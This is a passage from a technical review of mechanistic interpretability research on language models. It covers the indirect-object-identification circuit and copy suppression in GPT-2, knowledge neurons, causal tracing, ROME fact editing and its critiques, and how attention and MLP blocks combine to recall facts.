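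If the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something. John is still the giver, so the correct answer is still "Mary", but GPT-2 small now ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). The model therefore relies at least partly on repetition instead of grammatical role. It still ranked the correct name higher in about three quarters of cases, and the researchers say they don't fully understand what the circuit does on these prompts.

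The account has other gaps. It doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". It also leaves the MLP blocks running as normal, and the model depends on them. Ablating the first block reverses the sign of the logit difference, and so does ablating all the others together, although none of those matters much alone. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) identifies another missing input from 137 prompts on which the model gives the wrong name. The object in the sentence, such as the drink, changes how the S-inhibition heads read the information about the repeated name. Replacing the object's contribution restored the right answer on 107 of these prompts.

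### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then scored the whole circuit on their three criteria. Let M be the full model and C the circuit, and let F be the average logit difference on the task when everything outside the given set is mean-ablated. C \ K is the circuit without the heads in K.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so this should be small:

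|F(M) − F(C)|

The IOI circuit scored 0.46. In other words, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. (This figure depends on the type of ablation, as later tests showed.)

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit, this should be small:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

This criterion accounts for redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. But if the researcher then removes that circuit, the model still works, even though nothing remains of the explanation.

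Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then measured the gap between their logit differences. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. They then built subsets one head at a time, each time choosing from a random sample the head that widened the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit and the model can behave very differently when certain heads are removed. These sets mixed heads from several classes, such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and did not clearly show what the circuit was missing.

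**Minimality** requires every head to contribute something. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the other heads for which this is large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The subset K matters because a redundant head may make a difference only after its substitutes are removed. Every head in the circuit passed the test by changing the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value. This threshold is low, and some of the backup name movers barely met it.

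A comparison with a smaller circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. Wang and colleagues built a naive version with 13 heads, leaving out all the backup and negative name movers and some of the early heads. With a faithfulness score of 0.1, it matched the full model's performance more closely than their own 26-head circuit did. Only the completeness tests distinguished the two. When the researchers removed whole classes of heads, the naive circuit lost far more of its performance than the model did. But when they searched for the subsets of heads whose removal made each circuit differ most from the model, they found similarly large gaps for both. The 26-head circuit is a better explanation than the 13-head one, but it doesn't include every head the model can use for this task.

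### Backup heads and copy suppression

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they knew about, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, and other heads in the last three layers began to affect the output much more. The researchers classed the eight strongest of these, excluding heads already in the circuit, as backup name movers. Four behave much like name movers, while the others divide their attention differently, and one attends more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards having substitutes. Later work treats such self-repair after ablation as a general problem for measuring what a component does.

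The other surprise was that two heads, called negative name movers, attend to the right answer, "Mary", and consistently lower its logit. Without them, the circuit's logit difference rises from about 3.1 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident because training heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more specific explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict another "love" because the word is already there. Head 10.7 matches this prediction against the earlier text, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

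The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. When the model is predicting a token, the head's attention score is highest for an earlier copy of that token in 95.7% of cases. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, keeping only its negative effect on the tokens it attended to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the output. By this measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of what the head does.

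In the IOI circuit, the name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction as it would any other copied word. Wang and colleagues correctly described what the head does on IOI prompts, but those prompts were too narrow to show that it isn't specialised for names or indirect objects. This is a risk for any circuit found on a single task.

Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair. When the name movers are ablated, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. The two negative heads supplied 39% of the total increase in later heads' contributions after the ablation. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers aren't copying it. McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain which signal controls this. They also saw signs of copy suppression in other models but did not work out the mechanism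 there.

### The same heads in another task

A circuit for one kind of sentence in one small model is of limited use if every other model and task needs a different one. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found all the main steps of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium. The clearest difference was the negative head, which in GPT-2 medium helps the model choose the correct name by attending to the second "John" and lowering the logit of "John".

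They then traced the circuit for a task worded quite differently. The prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same as for IOI. Similar heads detect that the question repeats the word "pencil", and mostly the same mover heads copy the answer to the output. Three other heads replace the inhibition heads. They gather information about the question and direct the mover heads to the right colour. When the researchers blocked these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as choosing randomly among the three colours.

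GPT-2 medium always names one of the three colours in this task, but it names the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

Much of this gain is weak evidence about the circuit, because the experimenters had specified which colours were wrong. A head that directly lowers the logit of whatever it attends to will help if someone directs it at the wrong answers, and the negative head alone brought accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads are a better test, because in the IOI circuit they act mainly through the mover heads. Redirecting the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5% and shifted the movers' attention away from the wrong colours,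 as expected from the IOI circuit. So the connection between inhibition heads and movers also works on prompts with no people or gifts in them. This doesn't mean that any two tasks will share a circuit. Merullo and colleagues point to a published circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small that has essentially no heads in common with the IOI circuit.

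## Locating facts in the feed-forward layers, 2020 to 2024

The IOI circuit only copies a name from the prompt, so it doesn't show where a model retrieves facts that the prompt doesn't contain. Researchers looked for these facts in the MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer's layers.

### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each MLP neuron as one entry in a memory. If x is the vector that enters the block, then, leaving out constants,

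output of the block = sum over neurons i of f(x · k_i) × v_i

The key k_i consists of the neuron's input weights and the value v_i of its output weights. In the model they studied, the function f sets negative numbers to zero. The better x matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the block adds to the residual stream. (Attention heads also have keys and values, but a head computes them afresh for each input, while a neuron's are fixed weights.)

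To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled ten neurons from each layer. For each of the 160 neurons, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns concerned wording. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, more patterns concerned meaning. One neuron in layer 13 responded to unfinished time ranges ("between 3 pm and 7"), and one in layer 16 responded to television shows.

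The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to see which token it promotes most, then checked whether that token came next in the neuron's top example. It almost never did in layers 1 to 10. Starting at layer 11, the rate rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%), but for nearly all neurons the tokens still did not match. A single neuron also rarely determines the prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the token the whole block promoted most was not any single neuron's top token.

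Researchers still interpret MLP blocks this way. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula and compares neurons with the features that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, asked whether a few neurons could account for a single fact. They gave BERT sentences with a word missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored every MLP neuron at the position of the blank:

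score = a × (integral from α = 0 to 1 of P′(αa))

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is w, and P′ is the slope of P. They approximated the integral in 20 steps. For a single neuron, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), so by this definition the score is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if the neuron were zero-ablated.

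A neuron with a high score may be responding to the wording of the prompt instead of the fact. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues scored several phrasings of each fact and kept only the neurons that most phrasings shared. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. That number is partly a product of the method, because they adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five. The small overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

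Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. The drop is weak evidence, since Dai and colleagues had selected the neurons for nearly the same effect. In a more independent test on sentences from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence contained both the subject and the answer (masked), but only 0.019 when it contained just the subject.

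They also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output weights and adding a multiple of the new one's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same change to random neurons never worked. So these neurons influence the answer but usually don't determine it.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched every layer and every position in the prompt using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the input with noise. They took a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle", and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. They then repeated the noisy run, each time restoring the vector at one layer and position to its value from the run without noise. They measured the restored vector's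 effect as the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle".

Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, could complete correctly. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring single vectors had large effects at two sites. The late site, in the top layers at the last token of the prompt, was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the vector there. The early site, which was a new finding, was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring one vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

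A vector in the residual stream contains the output of everything before it, so the researchers also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. They restored ten adjacent layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect.

In a further test, they restored a vector at the last subject token but kept the outputs of all the MLP blocks at that position fixed at their values from the noisy run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of their effect. A low-layer vector therefore helps only if the MLP blocks above it can process it, whereas a higher-layer vector already contains the results of that processing. They found no such contrast when they froze the attention outputs instead.

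Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that the MLP blocks in the middle layers receive a vector that identifies the subject and add facts about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any one of the middle blocks could store any given fact. Dai and colleagues examined neurons only at the position of the blank, so they could not have found the early site. That may also be why the neurons they found were mostly near the top of the network.

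Individual prompts varied considerably around the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric", the model's prediction of the headquarters location did not depend on "Electric". In some prompts, no group of MLP blocks at the subject tokens had a clear effect.

### How much the trace depends on the method

Meng and colleagues found that the pattern held with other kinds of noise, and when they extended the noise to an extra token after the subject. Zhang and Nanda made a bigger change by replacing the subject with a different one. Across their 145 pairs of prompts, the peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL no longer stood out.

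Their evidence that noise damages the model's mechanisms comes from the IOI circuit. The name movers normally favour the right name, but when noise was added to the second mention of the subject, they split their attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. When the name was swapped instead, restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the normal logit difference, as expected from the circuit, but with noise it recovered only about half.

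Restoring several MLP layers together also gives a higher peak than restoring them one at a time and adding up their effects. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on neighbouring layers, the joint peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum, depending on the number of layers. The layers may do something together that none does alone, but in that case the result applies to the whole group and not to the layer at its centre.

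Even the importance of the last subject token depends on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the last token's total effect was 4.33 times that of the subject's middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. When they used noise instead and measured the logit difference, the last token's effect was only 0.77 times that of the middle tokens.

Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. The two methods also remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum leaves a famous landmark in the prompt, while noise can obscure even that the subject is a landmark. Some of the early site's effect under noise may therefore come from identifying what kind of thing the subject is.

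Rewording the prompt can also change which layer causal tracing identifies. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for this kind of analysis, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 using three different phrasings. Causal tracing supports a role for MLP blocks somewhere in the lower and middle layers, but it does not reliably assign a fact to a single layer.

### Writing a fact into one matrix

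Meng and colleagues' second line of evidence came from editing the model. If a middle MLP block stores facts, it should be possible to replace a fact by changing that block's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the block's second matrix, W, which turns neuron activations into the block's output.

They treat W as a memory for many pairs of vectors. In this case a key k is the pattern of activation across all the block's neurons, not the input weights of one neuron, and a value v is the output that the block should produce for that pattern. Put the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. If training has found the W that makes the squared error of WK ≈ V as small as possible, then

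W · C = V · Kᵀ, where C = K · Kᵀ

The edit should add a new pair, so that W_new · k_new = v_new, while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. Minimising the same error under this constraint gives

W_new · C = V · Kᵀ + λ · k_newᵀ

where λ is a vector still to be determined. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, so there is no need to know what the block already stores:

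W_new = W + λ · (C⁻¹ · k_new)ᵀ

The constraint then fixes λ:

λ = (v_new − W · k_new) / (k_newᵀ · C⁻¹ · k_new)

The added term is one column multiplied by one row, which is what makes the edit rank-one. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v_new − W · k_new) × (k_newᵀ · C⁻¹ · k) / (k_newᵀ · C⁻¹ · k_new)

The fraction at the end is 1 for the edited subject. If it were 0.1 for another subject, that subject's output would receive a tenth of the change. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text.

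To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they take k_new from the neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 random lead-in texts. They use gradient descent to find v_new, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", to preserve the model's information about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.

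The test set, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false facts to insert, along with paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column gives the percentage in which the correct answer for a similar subject is still more probable than the new one.

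| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Edits made by fine-tuning either spread to similar subjects or failed to carry over to paraphrases, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text describing him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still wrongly gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it had before the edit.

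Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and token positions. On average, edits generalized best at the last subject token in the middle layers, close to the early site. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noticed that this agreement held only for averages. If tracing locates facts, a fact traced to layer 17 should be easier to edit there than a fact traced elsewhere. They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could recall. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each of nine layers and how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of the new, false answer.

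At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Edits at layer 6 changed many facts that tracing had located in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to predict, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped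 most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost the same setup as tracing.

They suggested that an edit can override a fact without changing the layers that store it. For example, if the blocks at layers 16 to 20 add "Seattle" to the vector at "Needle", an edit at layer 6 that adds a strong enough signal for "Paris" to the same vector can still outweigh it when a later head reads from that position. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle block could store any fact, which is consistent with edits working across a wide range of layers. It also means that a successful edit at one layer doesn't show that the model normally uses that layer. More recently, Hochman and colleagues suggested that redundant paths to the same fact could explain the mismatch.

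Hase and colleagues still defend tracing as a way to find which vectors carry information about the answer. Tracing drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME does work better than at other positions. They see tracing and editing as ways to answer different questions.

Later results are mixed on how useful tracing is for choosing a layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work confirmed the weak correlation in other models, and it selects layers by their gradients instead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in the other, because edits there kept working well beyond the traced layers. Like Meng and colleagues' comparison, these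 correlations are across layers, so even 0.98 is consistent with a near-zero correlation across individual facts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still starts from tracing. It reproduced the traces on Google's Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10 on that basis, after also testing eight candidate ranges directly.

More generally, when researchers find an edit by optimisation, its success may be weak evidence that the edited components matter for the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness instead of facts about particular subjects. They used probes to pick out 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then trained the best possible edit at those heads. It made the model's answers about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning did. Trained edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well, and so did edits at 5 of 24 single heads chosen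 at random.

ROME also relies on optimisation, since gradient descent chooses v_new to produce the desired answer. A successful edit shows where researchers can change the model's behaviour, but not where the model stores the fact. To support a claim about location, they would at least have to show that equally well-optimised edits fail elsewhere, and Hase and colleagues found that edits at other layers usually succeed.

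### The same methods applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether these methods find facts at all. They applied the procedure of Dai and colleagues to agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "those horses" and "that horse". In BERT, the procedure identified one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Setting that neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "two" and "several", less likely, although the search had not included them.

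This looks like a neuron for grammatical number, but the same ablation lowered the probability of "scattered". Grammar allows "scattered rioting", and the word merely occurs more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron follows which words tend to appear together. The effect was also small. Zeroing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong form, whereas removing a single number unit from the LSTM had brought agreement across an attractor down to about chance. (Backups elsewhere in BERT may have hidden part of the effect.)

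Facts were no more concentrated than grammar by the same measures. Searches for either one led to a handful of neurons in the top layers. Causal tracing showed no clear division between an early and a late site for grammatical sentences, or for many individual facts.

Niu and colleagues then tested whether ROME changes a fact or only a response to certain words. After an edit meant to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model's output named a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache, but still a dentist for "tooth pain". On two larger sets of such tests, ROME nearly always changed the completion of the edited prompt but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms. Niu and colleagues argue that something that changes for one wording but not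 for an equivalent one isn't knowledge, and they call what MLP blocks store "token expression patterns".

These failures weaken some claims more than others. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that ROME's edits work in only one direction and that reversing a fact takes a second edit. A memory with subjects as its keys would behave that way, because "Canada" and "Rome" produce different keys. The failures do count against the idea that a model stores a single record of a fact and uses it however the question is phrased. The synonym test is a bigger problem for ROME, because two names for the same complaint should lead to the same treatment.

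Niu and colleagues also disagree with Hase and colleagues, who had suggested that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not help anyone edit it. Niu and colleagues argue that the understanding so far has been too narrow, and that reliable editing will require tracing the whole circuit. Meng and colleagues had described recall as a two-stage process but edited only the MLP blocks, leaving out the attention heads that carry the answer to the end of the prompt.

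## How a fact travels from the subject to the answer, 2023 to 2024

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how a fact gets from the subject to the end of the prompt in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model they collected about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple". They concluded that recall has three stages:

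1. Early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token ("Music"). This is enrichment.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In higher layers, attention heads at the last token read the subject's vector and extract the attribute that the prompt asks for ("Apple").

The vector at "Music" has no access to later words, so the model has to gather facts about Beats Music before it has any information about which one it will need.

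### Attention knockout

To find out when information reaches the last token, Geva and colleagues blocked the connections that could carry it. For a position r that normally attends to an earlier position c, they set

attention score from r to c = −∞, for every head in the layer

Attention knockout blocks the transfer of information from one position to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity. The softmax turns this score into a weight of zero and divides the weight among the remaining positions. Knockout shows which transfers the answer depends on, while causal tracing shows which vectors can restore an answer. Information blocked at only one layer can pass through the next, so Geva and colleagues blocked the transfer in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

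Blocking attention from the prompt's last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the subject's did, whether the subject came at the start of the prompt or later. Within the subject, the last token mattered most. In GPT-2 XL, blocking every subject token except the last usually left the answer unchanged. Blocking the last one and leaving a different subject token open typically lowered the probability by 50% to 100%.

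Part of the 60% drop has nothing to do with facts. Many prompts start with the subject, and blocking attention to the first token harms these models' predictions whatever that token is. When the first token was left unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. The method can also miss indirect routes. If "owned" has already picked up information from "Music" in an early layer, the last token can get it from "owned" even when its direct connection to "Music" is blocked.

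### From many facts to one

To see what enrichment adds, Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the model's output matrix, as if the model were about to predict a word there. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in an upper layer of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "Stark" and "armor". They then took the top 50 tokens for each subject and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP blocks at that position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. (Reading vectors through the output matrix is only approximate, especially in early layers.)

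For the extraction stage, the researchers checked which token the attention output at the last position promoted most in each layer. In GPT-2 XL, this token matched the model's final answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with only 31.3% for the MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%. When the researchers read the subject's vector directly, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads were not just copying the subject's most prominent attribute.

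The heads' weights also seem to hold some facts. Each head has an OV matrix that determines what it copies. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head's OV matrix mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. For instance, one head mapped "iPod" to "Apple". This complicates the idea that MLP blocks store facts and attention only moves them. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison of architectures, confirms the role of early MLP blocks in GPT-type models but finds that recall depends more on attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

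### Extraction as a linear map

An attention head applies a linear map to whatever it reads if its attention weights are fixed, so extraction by attention could be fairly simple even in a model with many nonlinear parts. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a single linear map could replace the model's computation for a whole relation, such as "plays the instrument".

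Let s be the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and o the vector at the end of the prompt after the last layer. With the wording of the prompt held fixed, the model computes o = F(s). Near a particular subject s₀, calculus gives the approximation

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W · (s − s₀) = W · s + b, where b = F(s₀) − W · s₀

W is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each entry of o for a small change in each entry of s. Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b for eight example subjects and averaged them. The result underestimated how far o moves, so they multiplied W by a constant β greater than 1, chosen once per model:

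predicted o = β · W · s + b

This method doesn't require training a probe, because W is computed from the model's own derivatives, though the researchers did search for the best layer for each relation.

They tested 47 relations, mostly factual but some involving common sense (the colour of a banana), grammar or social bias, and kept only examples that the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. The map did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding, before enrichment. A linear regression fitted to eight examples also did worse than the Jacobian.

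Linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. In most of the worst cases, the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer. So the model must sometimes extract facts in a more complicated way, and a relation's wording isn't enough to tell whether it does.

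They also used the map in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, they took o′ from a guitarist and changed the subject's vector by

Δs = W⁻¹ · (o′ − o)

(In practice they used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions in W.) When they tuned the layer and the inverse for editing, the success of these edits across relations had a correlation of 0.84 with how well the map predicted the model's answers. But for nearly all relations, editing worked more often than prediction did. As with ROME, an edit can succeed even where the explanation it is based on describes the model poorly.

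### Adding a vector

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a still simpler operation in GPT-2 medium, the addition of a vector. In word2vec, an older system, the vector from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is roughly the same as the vector from "China" to "Beijing". When they asked GPT-2 medium for the capital of Poland, with France and Paris as an example, the vector at the end of the prompt promoted "Poland" through the middle layers. Then the MLP block in layer 19 added a vector that changed the top token to "Warsaw".

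They inserted this vector into prompts unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated, at the point where the model was about to predict "China" again. On average, the capital rose from about 10th to 3rd in the model's ranking of next tokens, and it became the top token in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. The same approach worked better for capitalising words (53.5%) and worse for the past tense of verbs (7.8%). The mechanism appeared only for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital.

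This seems to conflict with the work on linear maps, in which Hernandez and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector worked poorly. But they added it to the subject's vector, which contains many facts, whereas Merullo and colleagues added theirs at the end of the prompt, after the model had already brought the country's name there. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) proposes a related restriction, that this arithmetic works only in the part of the activations that encodes meaning rather than information such as spelling.

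### Several weak contributions

In the three-stage account, the relation determines which attribute the last token extracts. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that much of recall in Pythia-2.8b needs less coordination than this. Several mechanisms each promote many answers, most of them wrong, and the right answer scores highest because it is the one they all promote.

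They measured each component's direct contribution to the logits, and split each head's contribution according to the tokens it attended to. If u_t is the part of the output matrix that scores token t, then, up to a rescaling,

contribution to the logit of t from position j = (attention weight to j) × u_tᵀ · W_OV · x_j

On 106 prompts covering ten relations, they distinguished four mechanisms, all acting at the last token:

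- **Subject heads** get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the subject, often whatever the question. One still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers to the question, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
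- **Mixed heads** draw on both.
- **MLP blocks** also promote many answers of the right type. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", their combined output favours the token "Niger".

These supplied 18%, 24%, 27% and 30% of the right answer's logit, measured relative to the average token and leaving out some components that suppress the answer.

For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", two mixed heads together favor the correct answer, "Italy", although one of them favors "Rome" on its own. Head 26.8 adds 1.206 to the logit of "Rome" and 1.072 to that of "Italy", while head 23.22 adds 0.938 to "Rome" and 1.257 to "Italy". The totals are 2.144 for "Rome" and 2.329 for "Italy".

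In the full output, "Italy" ranks first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. The next table uses invented numbers to show how all four mechanisms could combine to produce that order. The contributions to "Italy" in the table are close to the average shares.

| Mechanism | Italy | Albania | Rome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject heads | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Mixed heads | 2.7 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
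| MLP blocks | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10.0 | 6.5 | 4.6 |

The subject heads add most to "Rome", and the relation heads and MLP blocks add most to "Albania". Only the mixed heads add most to "Italy", by a margin of 0.5. But "Italy" is the only word that gets a large contribution from all of these components. Its total logit is 3.5 higher than that of "Albania", which makes it about 33 times as probable.

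Chughtai and colleagues also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the output. On the country prompts, removing any one of the four at least tripled the model's loss. On the sports prompts, removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%, so the mechanisms' relative importance depends on the relation.

These results suggest a second explanation for the knockout experiments. Blocking attention to the relation could hurt the prediction because the last token no longer has the information it needs to select a fact, as Geva and colleagues proposed, or because the relation heads no longer promote countries. Chughtai and colleagues found some support for the first explanation in subject heads that attend more to the subject when the prompt asks for a matching fact, but they found only a handful, all for facts about countries. Both explanations can hold, though additive contributions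 matter more in this model.

The mechanisms overlap, however. Head 23.22 promotes "Italy" even through its attention to the relation tokens, because those tokens have already picked up information about the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped all but the last of them from attending to the Colosseum, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth in that part of the head's output. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, relation heads often promoted the right answer in this way. The researchers call their boundaries between head types somewhat arbitrary and expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits.

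Relation heads would affect the logits of two countries, such as "Italy" and "France", about equally, so their effect would mostly cancel in the logit difference. For the same reason, as Chughtai and colleagues point out, the IOI circuit leaves out whatever makes the model predict a name at all.

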